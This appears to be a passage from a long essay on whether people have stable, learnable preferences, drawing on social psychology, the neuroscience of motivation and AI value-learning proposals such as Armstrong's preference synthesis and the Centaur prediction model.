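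Turchin accepts that a rough list of preferences might predict, say, 80% of a person's choices, which would be enough for a shop deciding whether to stock red or green T-shirts. But he expects the list to fail for decisions unlike any people have faced, such as whether to copy human minds into computers, and people may want advanced AI to help with those.

### Hurried seminarians

Much of Turchin's evidence comes from social psychology, where many experiments seem to show that circumstances affect people's behavior more than their values do.

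*From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) describes an experiment with 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary in December 1970. Each student walked to another building to record a short talk. About half were asked to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a robbery victim whom a priest has passed by, and the others about jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they were late, some to go straight over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

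Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some kind of help, compared with 45% of the middle group and 10% of those who were late. The groups were small, at 8, 22 and 10 students, so one more helper among the late students would have doubled their rate. Questionnaires about the students' types of religious commitment didn't predict who would help. Philosophers have relied heavily on results like these. Croom (2014) quotes Gilbert Harman's conclusion that "we need to abandon all talk of virtue and character".

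The study's data don't support the common retelling that even preparing a talk on the Good Samaritan makes no difference to whether people help. Among students given the parable, 10 of 19 helped, against 6 of 21 given the other topic. The difference was not statistically significant, but *Good Samaritans in experiments*, a forum post on the study's statistics, points out that an experiment too small to detect an 80% increase in helping can't show that there was no increase. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald made a similar objection in 1975.

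The effect of hurry is better supported, but Darley and Batson's explanation of it doesn't fit Turchin's view very well. Some late students said afterwards that they hadn't seen the scene as calling for a decision. Others arrived looking anxious, and Darley and Batson suggest that these students felt "conflict, rather than callousness", because the experimenter was relying on them. A student torn between two obligations has values, and being late changes which one the student acts on. Batson and other colleagues tested this explanation in *Failure to Help When in a Hurry* (1978), the closest study to a well-known replication, and found that hurry reduced helping mostly when participants thought the experimenter badly needed them.

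Other work on time pressure is mixed. *Nonzero-Sum Time Perception Is Associated with Greater Willingness to Help* cites several earlier findings that people help less when time is short. In both experiments of *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, however, people under time pressure chose to help more often, but they were answering moral dilemmas rather than encountering someone in distress.

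### The 0.3 ceiling

Turchin also cites a figure from *The Person and the Situation*, by the psychologists Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett. They put the highest correlation one can expect between a person's traits and her behaviour in a new situation at about 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If half of all people are generous and half of all people stop to help, a correlation of 0.3 means that 65% of the generous people stop, and 35% of the others.

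That is a modest improvement on a coin toss, but situations do little better. In the seminary study, hurry correlated with helping at −0.37, or −0.42 when Darley and Batson graded how much help each student gave. In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of several famous situational experiments into correlations and got figures of around 0.4. So anyone who dismisses values because they predict single acts badly has nearly as much reason to dismiss situations.

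Trait research has also replicated fairly well. In *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?*, Christopher Soto (2019) retested 78 published links and confirmed about 87% of them, though they were typically about three quarters as strong as first reported. The outcomes were things like health and success at work, so these results don't raise the limit on how well traits predict a single act.

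### Swapped faces and arbitrary prices

Two other experiments bear more directly on whether people have a stored preference that they can look up. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On 3 of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed the swap at once in about 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% counting those who later said they had suspected something. In the other trials, participants explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected, sometimes citing features that only that face had.

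Johansson and Hall call this *choice blindness*. They and other groups have replicated it with jam, tea, moral opinions and political opinions. In one study during a Swedish election campaign, people detected only 22% of the answers that the experimenters had secretly reversed on a political questionnaire. In later work on faces, participants who had accepted a swap tended to prefer the face they had originally rejected when they chose again. So if an assistant asks the woman what she wants, a false record of her last answer could change her next one. This doesn't show that she had no preference in the first place, because people who miss a swap between two strangers' faces may still notice one that involves someone they care about, such as their child.

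The anchoring experiment with social security numbers mentioned earlier comes from Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec's *"Coherent Arbitrariness"* (2003). They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products at a price equal to the last two digits of their number, and then asked for the most they would pay. The students knew they might really have to buy. Those whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The price level was arbitrary, but nearly all the students, whatever their number, valued the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the worse one.

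This result has replicated less well than choice blindness. A Swedish team found a smaller effect in 2010. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found little anchoring for ordinary goods in 2012. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated a companion experiment, in which people named a price for listening to unpleasant noises, and got a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Random numbers probably do shift some prices, especially for unfamiliar things, but the keyboard figures look like the high end of the range. Even taken at face value, they cast doubt on only part of what an assistant might learn. It could get the woman's ranking of keyboards and trackballs right and still badly misjudge how much money either was worth to her.

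The Stanford Prison Experiment, which Turchin calls the most famous example, should carry little weight. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo paid young men to act as guards and prisoners in a mock prison. He ended the study after six days because the guards had become abusive. In *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), Thibault Le Texier used the project's own archive to show that the organisers had told the guards how to treat the prisoners and had pressed reluctant guards to be tougher. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a mock prison for the BBC without such instructions, the guards never settled into their role.

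*Social Psychology's Empty-Self Metaphor and the Replication Crisis* argues more generally that a century of emphasis on situations has encouraged psychologists to treat the self as an empty vessel that circumstances fill. It says this assumption underlay research on social priming, the idea that slight cues steer people's behaviour without their noticing. Many priming results later failed to replicate. Turchin uses almost the same image when he calls people vessels in which values appear and disappear.

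### Needs and motives as black boxes

Psychologists of motivation have a related argument. Deci and Ryan's theory includes a need for competence, which is meant to explain why monkeys work at puzzles that bring no food and why people study a subject for years without pay. Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, object that this need is a black box, because psychologists treat it as the origin of behaviour without explaining what it consists of or how it produces anything. They don't object that the theory just restates the behaviour by saying people seek mastery because they have a need to seek it, and they grant that the need predicts behaviour nobody had in mind when proposing it.

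This makes its effects hard to measure. Suppose researchers want to know whether satisfying the need for competence improves results in a maths exam. They should hold self-esteem constant if it is a separate influence, but not if it is part of the need, and the theory doesn't settle which it is.

As an alternative, Murayama and Jach describe an agent that finds information rewarding. It notices a gap in its knowledge, estimates how rewarding the missing information would be, and looks for it if the estimate is high enough. Finding the information makes similar information more attractive, and the new knowledge exposes new gaps. The agent keeps exploring and learning as if it had a need for competence, although no part of the model represents such a need. On their account, "need for competence" is the name people give to this pattern.

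Psychologists and philosophers replied in the same issue. Kennon Sheldon and Richard Ryan object that a gap in someone's knowledge motivates her only if she wants to fill it, so the model contains a motive that it doesn't name. Murayama and Jach had already conceded something close to this, but they think narrower motives are themselves easier to explain. Sheldon and Ryan also point to trials in which training teachers to support pupils' autonomy improved the pupils' engagement. Murayama and Jach think these trials show that the training works, but not whether it works by meeting a need.

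The philosopher Andrea Scarantino argues that a cause is something one can change to change something else, and that the need for competence causes exploration by this standard. If a lower-level explanation always ruled out the higher-level one, only subatomic physics would cause anything. He seems right about causes in general, but it is less clear that anyone can change a need for competence and nothing else, when researchers don't agree on what that need includes. Scarantino himself suspects that the term covers too much, since it is used to explain both a student trying out university courses and a rat trying out a maze.

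Jutta Heckhausen and Falko Rheinberg deny that there is a black box. Older theories of achievement already predict, for instance, that people who hope for success will choose tasks of moderate difficulty and those who fear failure will avoid them. Murayama and Jach answer that such theories describe what people do once they value something, not how they come to value it.

The reply closest to Turchin's position came from Marko Jurjako, who suggests treating higher motives as useful fictions, like the equator or the average person. Murayama and Jach accepted the suggestion. But the equator is an odd example to cite against objectivity, because a sailor can be wrong about which side of it she is on even though it isn't a physical object.

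### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett worked out this idea in *Real Patterns* (1991). He asks the reader to imagine rows of black and white dots that form broad stripes, with some stray dots as noise. If 9 of 900 dots are out of place, describing the stripes and listing the 9 exceptions is much shorter than giving the colour of every dot. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more compact than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. Beliefs and desires are patterns of this sort in what people do. They let an observer predict a great deal of behaviour from very little information, without knowing anything about the mechanism that produces it.

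So a theory of the woman's motivation can be better or worse even if it names no hidden object. A theory that she wants to starve, for example, would need an exception for every meal she eats. Dennett also allows for ties, in which two observers find different patterns in the same behaviour, one simpler but with more exceptions and the other more complicated but with fewer. The observers may attribute different desires to her and even predict different things, and there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them right. This is close to Turchin's mountain, but it applies only to theories that compress her behaviour about equally well.

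The patterns in people's behaviour are also stronger than the 0.3 ceiling suggests. If any two single acts correlate at r, the average of k acts correlates with the average of another k acts at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r at 0.3 and k at 10, this comes to 3 divided by 3.7, or about 0.81. The formula assumes that all pairs of acts correlate equally, but the psychologist Seymour Epstein found a similar pattern in 1979 when people kept daily records of their feelings and behaviour. One day predicted another poorly, while averages over a couple of weeks were very stable. An assistant might have little idea whether the woman will want cake tonight but still know fairly accurately how often she wants it in a month.

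Some preferences hardly need averaging, because nearly everyone, nearly all the time, would rather not suffer an injury, lose a child or have all their friends turn against them. An AI that respected only these preferences would avoid many of the worst outcomes. Turchin answers that nobody knows how to write a complete and safe list of them, and that a machine could misread a short list. Both problems concern how to state the preferences and get a machine to follow them, so they give no reason to doubt that people have them.

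The evidence supports a narrower claim than Turchin's conclusion. It gives little reason to believe that people have one stored set of values that is detailed enough to settle every choice and that their speech, feelings and behaviour all reflect. It gives even less reason to think that people have no stable wants, or that every account of those wants is as good as any other. The claim is strongest for choices a person has never faced, because there are no earlier occasions to average over. Turchin suggested to Armstrong that he may have no preference between tea and coffee until someone offers them, and that the preference he then forms may depend on how the person asks. Armstrong replied that his tastes, his general liking for pleasure and his views on how to make new choices could settle the matter. They probably could for tea and coffee, but it is much less clear that they could settle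 a decision about copying his mind into a computer, where his answer might depend mostly on how the question was worded.

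## The view that the brain can decide

Turchin doubts that a layer of values lies beneath what a person says, feels and does. Other researchers hope to find one in the brain, or at least mechanisms that show which theory of motivation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because their observer sees only a person's policy. Two computer programs can give the same output for every input and still work differently, and a programmer can see the difference by reading their code. Present bias, costly temptation and display also describe different mechanisms. For example, if resisting cake is unpleasant, as costly temptation holds, something in the woman's brain should register the strain on an evening when someone talks her out of eating it, whereas present bias requires no such strain.

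### Wanting and liking

Brain evidence has had its best success so far with two theories that can hardly ever be told apart by choices alone. In the first, animals and people pursue what they enjoy, and pursue it harder the more they enjoy it. In the second, separate brain processes produce pursuit and enjoyment, though animals and people still usually pursue what they enjoy. A rat that stops eating may have lost its enjoyment of food or its urge to get it, and a record of its meals would look the same either way.

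In the 1980s most neuroscientists held a version of the first theory, in which pleasure came from dopamine, a chemical that some nerve cells use to signal to others. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe the experiments that changed their minds. To measure enjoyment separately from pursuit, Kent Berridge used facial expressions. Human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. Berridge and his colleagues expected drugs that block dopamine to reduce rats' reactions to sweetness, but the drugs made no difference.

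They then used a toxin to destroy the dopamine connections. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two regions important for reward, the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum, never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own. But when the experimenters ran a sweet solution into the rats' mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats. They could even be trained to dislike the taste, and then gaped at it. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats keener to get and eat food, but their faces showed no extra pleasure. Berridge calls the process behind pursuit *wanting* and the process behind enjoyment *liking*. Wanting in this sense is a pull toward a reward, or toward a cue that predicts one, and it need not be conscious.

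Studies of humans support the same conclusion. Suppressing dopamine makes people say they want food or drugs less, but doesn't lower their ratings of how pleasant these are. People with Parkinson's disease, whose brains are short of dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless, but pressed the cocaine button more often.

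Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on this split in 1993. In vulnerable people, repeated bouts of drug use make the dopamine system more reactive to the drug and its cues, so their wanting grows while their liking stays the same or declines. Berridge adds in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that tolerance and withdrawal can mask this change while a person is using the drug, but that the change grows over weeks of abstinence and can last for years. This would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal ends, which is hard to explain on the older view that they take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal.

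Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, found a more extreme case of this split. They made neurons in rats' central amygdala sensitive to light, and switched on a laser whenever a rat came within two centimetres of a metal rod that gave electric shocks. Control rats soon learned to stay away and averaged 1.75 shocks a day over three days. Rats whose laser activated neurons with D1 dopamine receptors averaged about 14.5, and they climbed over a barrier to reach the rod. They took about 2 shocks on the fourth day, when the laser stayed off, and about 11.5 on the fifth, when it came back on.

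Enjoyment of the laser can hardly be the main reason the rats kept taking shocks. Four of them never worked for the laser by itself when they had the chance, and these still averaged 13.8 shocks a day, against 17.1 for those that did. Four is a small group, so enjoyment may have contributed something. An assistant that inferred preferences from choices alone would conclude that these rats like electric shocks.

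Licking one's lips is behaviour, so a full policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense would include it. The brain experiments add evidence that pursuit and lip-licking depend on different parts of the brain. Treating lip-licking as a sign of pleasure is still an assumption, though almost anybody would accept it.

It is less clear how often wanting and liking separate in ordinary life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats the split as a departure from the norm that at least often involves artificial interference with dopamine, or conditions such as addiction. Robinson and Berridge are also reviewing their own theory, and they quote prominent addiction researchers who still write as if a loss of dopamine dulled pleasure. A separate review, *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, covers how well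 the theory fits opioids. The basic result in rats seems solid, because experiments that block, destroy or stimulate the dopamine system all support it. But for the woman in the kitchen, wanting cake and liking it probably go together on most evenings.

### Three ways of choosing

The brain may also have several ways of working out what to do. Muehlhauser took three of them from the work of the neuroscientist Peter Dayan. The planning system, which researchers call model-based, predicts where each action will lead and how good that would be. The habit system, called model-free, only keeps a score for each action. After every attempt it moves the score Q part of the way toward the reward r that followed:

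Q ← Q + α(r − Q), where α is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese worth 10, and someone then poisons the cheese, making it worth −10. A planning rat that knows about the poison stops at once. A rat that runs on habit still has a score of 10 for pressing the lever. If the learning rate α is 0.2, the first poisoned meal lowers that score only to 6, so the rat presses again.

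The third system, the Pavlovian one, makes animals approach things like food and withdraw from threats, whether or not that helps. In a 1986 experiment, Wayne Hershberger made a food dish move away when chicks walked toward it and move closer when they walked away. The chicks kept walking toward it.

All three systems might affect what the woman does. Her planning could produce the morning request, while habit takes her to the cupboard after dinner and the sight of the cake makes her reach for it. This would explain her year of records without assuming that she discounts the future. Muehlhauser and Helm report that some neurons in primates fire at rates that track the expected value of each available action, and that another mechanism picks the action with the highest value or the first to pass a threshold. They hoped that researchers could read a consistent set of preferences from the planning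 system before the other systems interfere.

This depends on the brain being divided in that way, which Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, doubts. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, he suggests that neuroscientists borrowed the distinction between model-based and model-free learning from AI, where it is natural whether or not it matters in the brain. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves say that the dopamine system adjusts both kinds of valuation. Behavioural tests can distinguish planning from habit in some tasks, but that doesn't establish that the brain has two separate sets of preferences.

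### Seven inherited systems

A theory of how brains choose doesn't explain why food, safety or company is rewarding. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp looked for the answer in old structures deep in the brain, which people share with other mammals. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) summarises the seven emotional systems that Panksepp and Lucy Biven described.

| System | What it leads animals to do | Main brain areas or chemicals |
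|---|---|---|
| Seeking | Explore, and search for food or shelter | Dopamine system, including the nucleus accumbens |
| Rage | Attack a specific threat | Medial amygdala, medial hypothalamus, periaqueductal gray |
| Fear | Freeze, then flee | Central amygdala, anterior and medial hypothalamus, periaqueductal gray |
| Lust | Court and mate | Anterior and ventromedial hypothalamus |
| Care | Tend offspring and others they love | Ventromedial hypothalamus, oxytocin system |
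| Panic/grief | Seek company after separation | Periaqueductal gray, ventral septal area, anterior cingulate |
| Play | Play-fight, taking turns at being dominant | Midline thalamus, less precisely located |

Sarma and Hay treat these systems as only part of human values, which they divide into mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of cultural history. They propose that an AI start with the mammalian part as a rough guess and refine it by watching people. Without such a start, a household robot might cook the family cat because it has correctly inferred that the cat is nutritious. A robot that began with some notion of care would need fewer examples to get this right, and so would have fewer chances to do harm. As a test, they suggest inferring goals separately from videos of people and videos of other mammals, once the technology allows it, and comparing the results.

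Turchin and Denkenberger asked why the starting point should be mammals rather than, say, vertebrates. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), a later statement of the proposal, allows that people may share their emotional mechanisms with other vertebrates and with animals more broadly.

A more serious problem is that an AI can't learn what people want from their behaviour if it has opinions only about rewards. The count of planners in the two-situation kitchen showed that an observer with no opinion about planners learns nothing about the woman's wants by watching her. Mammalian values may be a sensible first guess, and much safer than none. But Sarma and Hay intend the AI to refine that guess by observation, and for that it also needs an account of how people turn wants into actions.

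### Concepts that carry a feeling

Seven inherited systems also leave out most of what people call their values, such as honesty or privacy. Sotala tries to explain how a brain could come to value such things. In reinforcement learning, *reward* is what an agent receives now, while the *value* of a situation is the reward it can expect from there on. A brain that learns this way needs to group situations with similar prospects. Sotala suggests that these groups are our concepts, and that the brain stores a concept's value at least partly as a good or bad feeling attached to it. Someone who has been assaulted on a street may later feel afraid at the thought of walking there, because the value of the assault has spread to the situations that come before it.

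Sotala's evidence from AI is a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, it represented two screens as similar if their expected rewards were similar, even when they looked different. A system built to learn a person's values could therefore first find out what rewards her, then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them.

Sotala acknowledges that the proposal isn't specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against desires they endorse. For example, "cake" and "healthy" presumably both carry good feelings for the woman, and the definition doesn't predict which will guide her choice at dinner.

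Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that values of this sort have to be learned, because the genome can't specify them directly. It can connect a reward to sweetness, since everyone's tongue has the same receptors for it, but not to a person's concept of family or fairness. The brain forms those concepts during life, and nothing in the genome specifies which neurons will represent them.

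Turner and Quintin Pope developed this into *shard theory*. In their account, inborn rewards are fairly simple, and each reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. A baby who gets juice after reaching for a cup becomes more likely to reach for cups. Over the years such tendencies combine into "shards", each of which becomes active in certain contexts and pushes for certain outcomes. The woman would have one shard that favours cake, active when cake is in view, and another that favours her diet, which is the only one of the two active in the morning. No single reward function lies behind both. If this is right, a map of Panksepp's systems describes the origins of her values but not her current values, and learned values will be laid out differently in every brain.

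Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, replied that animals already had circuits for tracking food, mates and the state of their own bodies before brains became complex, and that newer learned models could attach to those circuits. Turner accepted the point about bodily needs but didn't see how it made love of family much easier to specify.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes agrees with Turner that the genome has no list of a person's future concepts. With his own model, he tries to explain how inborn drives influence those concepts anyway. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, and learns from scratch during life. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It supplies the rewards and runs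 circuits that the genome specifies.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which Byrnes first posted in 2024, uses fear of spiders as an example. A circuit in the brainstem reacts to a small skittering shape and makes the heart race, but it has no concept of a spider. A group of cells in the learning part of the brain receives signals from the person's whole picture of the world and learns to predict when that reaction is about to happen. In time, the cells respond to the word "spider", or to a friend's warning that there is one behind the door, and their prediction is enough to set off the reaction. Byrnes calls such predictors Thought Assessors. They let inborn circuits respond to concepts that the genome could not have anticipated.

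He explains social motives in the same way, with more steps. Inborn detectors for faces and voices turn on a signal that means, roughly, "thinking about a person". While the signal is on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body, so that the steering part can treat any feeling that comes up as the other person's. Another circuit makes the pleasure of people we like rewarding and the pleasure of people we hate unpleasant. Since the other person is often thinking about us at such moments, for example when our eyes meet, the same circuit would also make it rewarding to be liked or admired. *Social drives 1* splits the circuit's effects into four streams of reward, called sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation.

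This would change the dispute over the woman's request. The display theory treats her wish for a good reputation as a rival to a sincere wish for a healthy diet. Byrnes thinks the drive to be admired is central to both status-seeking and norm-following. If so, she may have learned to care about her diet because approval felt good, and she may now care about it sincerely. Brain research might then show that both theories distinguish sincere motives from reputational ones in the wrong way.

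Some recent evidence for the basic division comes from *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review of new atlases of the cells in the mouse brain. Most neurons are in the cortex and cerebellum, but the greatest variety of neuron types is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. This would be expected if the learning regions grow by copying a few general-purpose parts, while the steering regions need a special circuit for each drive or reflex. Stimulating particular groups of cells in the steering regions of rodents can produce thirst, itch, nausea or something like loneliness.

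The variety of cells fits Byrnes's division, but it would also fit a brainstem that handled swallowing, breathing and other reflexes and did little to shape what people value. Nor does that variety test the Thought Assessors. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details" and expects that testing it would take very large brain-mapping projects. Byrnes is very confident of the division and the predictors, but much less confident of his particular social circuits, and the May 2026 version of that work, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, is still subtitled "a sketch". A commenter on *Social drives 2* objected that a reward for approval can keep a norm going but can't explain how people came to enforce it, especially a harmless one about clothes. Byrnes proposed in reply that social patterns first arise from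 non-social causes.

### From brain activity to a state of mind

Some of the findings behind these proposals may be wrong. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) raised this concern about their own approach in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*. They cited very low replication rates in several sciences and asked for a dedicated effort to repeat the key studies before anyone builds their findings into an AI. They also reported a challenge to Panksepp's whole field from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who thinks that people largely construct emotions through social inference, and that the evidence for inborn emotional systems may rest on questionable interpretations of unreliable studies.

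The worry is justified. To show that moral judgements depend on context, Muehlhauser and Helm cite a finding that a smell too faint to notice consciously can change them. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the studies on disgust and moral judgement and found a small effect that might disappear once corrected for unpublished results.

Even a reliable measurement of brain activity can be hard to interpret. Researchers often see a region become active and conclude that the person is in the state of mind they associate with it. This works only if other states rarely activate the same region. In 2006 the psychologist Russell Poldrack used a database of brain-imaging studies to check this for Broca's area, a region well known for its role in language. If he assumed a 50% chance that a task involved language, activity in Broca's area raised that chance to only 69%.

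Panksepp's systems have the same problem, since parts of the hypothalamus serve four of the seven. The central amygdala belongs to the fear system, but Nguyen and Berridge made rats seek out a shock by stimulating it with a laser. An observer who saw activity there might therefore wrongly conclude that an animal was afraid. The result also depended on the type of cell, because stimulating neurons there that release a stress hormone produced no attraction. Ordinary brain scanners can't distinguish such cells in people, whom an AI would need to understand.

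### Which system to serve

Suppose neuroscience overcomes all of this, and the assistant gets a perfect reading of the woman's brain one evening. The reading would probably rule out some theories. For example, if nothing in her brain responded to who was listening when she asked for the lock, that would be strong evidence against the display theory. But the reading might also show that she wants the cake and would enjoy it, that her planning favours fruit, and that she feels good at the thought of being someone who keeps to a diet. The assistant would know all this and still have to decide what to serve. Lewis's interpreter likewise needed principles as well as the physical facts about Karl.

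The choices made in these proposals don't follow from neuroscience. Muehlhauser and Helm favour the planning system because they expect people to endorse it on reflection. Sotala favours liking over wanting, but calls this an intuition that needs further study. Anatomy doesn't separate noble motives from base ones either. Chen and Macosko, like Byrnes, place compassion and curiosity among the inborn drives of the steering part, alongside hunger and thirst.

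Sotala's intuition is easy to share in the case of the rats, but harder in the case of some human pursuits. A helper guided by wanting would let the rat without dopamine starve beside its food and would hand the other rat its electrified rod, while a helper guided by liking would do neither. A woman who trains for a marathon in the rain, or sits up all night with a sick child, is also pursuing something she doesn't much enjoy, but few people would want a helper to talk her out of it.

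## The view that an adequate theory, or none, is enough

Even if the assistant could read the woman's brain perfectly, it would still have to decide which of her systems to serve. But it may not have to get this exactly right. Turchin objected that different models of the mind could yield different preferences. Armstrong agreed, but asked whether either result would be dramatically wrong. He said that his plan contains many free choices and aims only to be OK. A more radical option is to drop the theory. A system that can predict what a person will do or say could act on the prediction without any account of why she does it.

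### A synthesis that only has to be adequate

Armstrong's research agenda starts from what goes on in a person's head, because he and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal what she wants. People constantly imagine situations and judge them. Armstrong calls a judgement a *partial preference* if it compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor, or walking through an alley safely or getting mugged there. He grants that counting these judgements as preferences is a normative assumption that no fact forces anyone to make.

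Nobody has more than a few such comparisons in mind at once, so the AI would have to ask about the rest or estimate the answers. Armstrong allows only questions that a person can answer without being led far from her ordinary frame of mind, because a clever series of questions could create preferences she didn't have before. The AI then groups similar preferences, extends each group to situations she hasn't considered, puts them on a common scale and adds them up, giving some more weight than others. Strongly held preferences get more weight, and preferences about bizarre situations get less. Her preferences about her own preferences raise or lower the other weights. The result is a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world, including her own state. Armstrong wants a utility function mainly because he expects it to stay stable in an agent that can modify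 itself.

Suppose at dinner the woman's taste for cake has a weight of 6 and her preference for good health a weight of 5, so the sum favours cake. If she strongly wishes she cared less about sweets, the wish might cut the first weight to 4, and the sum would then favour fruit. A mild wish that cut it only to 5.5 would still favour cake. Armstrong intends this because he doesn't want a vague ideal to overrule a strong love.

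Armstrong also argues that a rough version of the ideal utility function would be enough. His example is an AI that ends all meaningful contact between people because contact is sometimes painful. Anyone can see that most people's preferences count against this, so a very intelligent AI could see it too. He therefore expects even a poor approximation to avoid terrible outcomes, though it might differ greatly from the ideal by some formal measure.

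One reader objected that the AI's intelligence is no reason to trust the synthesis if a separate procedure produces the utility function before the AI receives it. Armstrong replied that the AI would be approximating an ideal procedure that people had already defined. The argument therefore depends on people defining that procedure well, and parts of it are still vague. Another reader valued positive conscious experiences but didn't know how to extend this preference to every physical system, because nobody knows which systems are conscious. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't do this. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he tried the method on a simple agent with contradictory preferences and came to think there might be a cleaner way to combine them.

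Turchin would settle for less than a utility function. He wants an AI that follows human norms and does as he asks, so that it brings him tea without killing his cat or filling the universe with teapots. Armstrong thought his own method would lead to much the same behaviour in practice, because people like having their orders obeyed and an AI would need to be very sure it had a better option before it disobeyed.

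The tolerance argument is fairly convincing for disasters that anyone would recognise, but weaker for mistakes that look like success. If the costly temptation theory is right, for example, the nightly reminder harms the woman, but an observer who saw her eating fruit would probably call it a good result. Whether small errors in a theory lead only to small errors in the inferred preferences is partly a mathematical question, and there are proofs on both sides.

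### Several theories at once

The assistant could also keep all three theories and give each a probability. On the figures used earlier, the lock is never worse for the woman than the reminder, so the assistant can rule out the reminder whichever theory is right.

The assistant needs probabilities to choose between the lock and doing nothing. If it assigns 50% to present bias, 30% to costly temptation and 20% to display, the lock is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 on average, slightly more than the 8 she gets if the assistant does nothing. The lock is the better choice as long as the probability of display is below 25%.

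A more cautious assistant might act only when every theory implies that it should. It would leave the cupboard open, because the lock does harm on the display theory. This protects her if she never wanted the lock, but if her request was sincere, she loses 2 units every evening. The assistant also becomes less useful with every theory its designers add, because a new theory can rule out an action but can't bring back one that another theory has ruled out.

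The probabilities may not stay spread across the theories for long. Suppose one theory gives a 95% chance that she eats the cake when it is within reach, and another gives 90%. Each evening that she eats it multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 95/90. After 100 such evenings the odds have grown more than 200-fold, and after 365 about 370 million-fold. The assistant becomes practically certain of the first theory, even though its only advantage was a slightly better estimate of how often she gives in, and both theories may be wrong about what she wants.

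A theory can also outweigh the others by assigning much larger values. Suppose there is a fourth theory, with a probability of 1%, on which locking the cupboard humiliates her so badly that it is worth −1,000, while doing nothing is still worth 8. If the other three theories share the remaining 99% in the same proportions as before, the lock is worth 0.99 × 8.4 − 10, or about −1.7, so the assistant leaves the cupboard open because of a theory it considers almost certainly false.

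One remedy is to put the theories on a common scale, as Armstrong does with preferences, for example by counting each theory's best option as 1 and its worst as 0. The lock then wins easily again. But rescaling can change which option wins. With the original three theories, display at 40% and the other two at 30% each, the raw figures favour doing nothing by 8 to 6.8, while the rescaled ones favour the lock by 0.60 to 0.55. Rescaling would also reduce the influence of a theory that was right about a real catastrophe. Nothing in her year of dinners shows which scale to use.

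### Prediction without a theory

The best-known attempt to predict human choices without a theory of them is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's openly released language model, on the Psych-101 dataset, which contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments, all written out in ordinary English. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and sees how many points each choice wins. The training adjusted the model to predict the participant's next choice.

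Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing and compared Centaur with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. They scored each model by the probability it gave to the choice a person actually made. Their averages work out to a typical probability of about 64% for Centaur, 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where they compared them. It also did better on a familiar task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships, and on a task with three slot machines, which the training data lacked. It beat the original Llama on logic problems, which they had excluded from the training.

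Centaur can also help people build theories. In one experiment, participants chose between two products using ratings from four experts. Binz and colleagues had another language model suggest a rule to explain the choices, then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted but the rule missed. After they revised the rule to account for these choices, it fitted the data as well as Centaur did, and people could still understand it.

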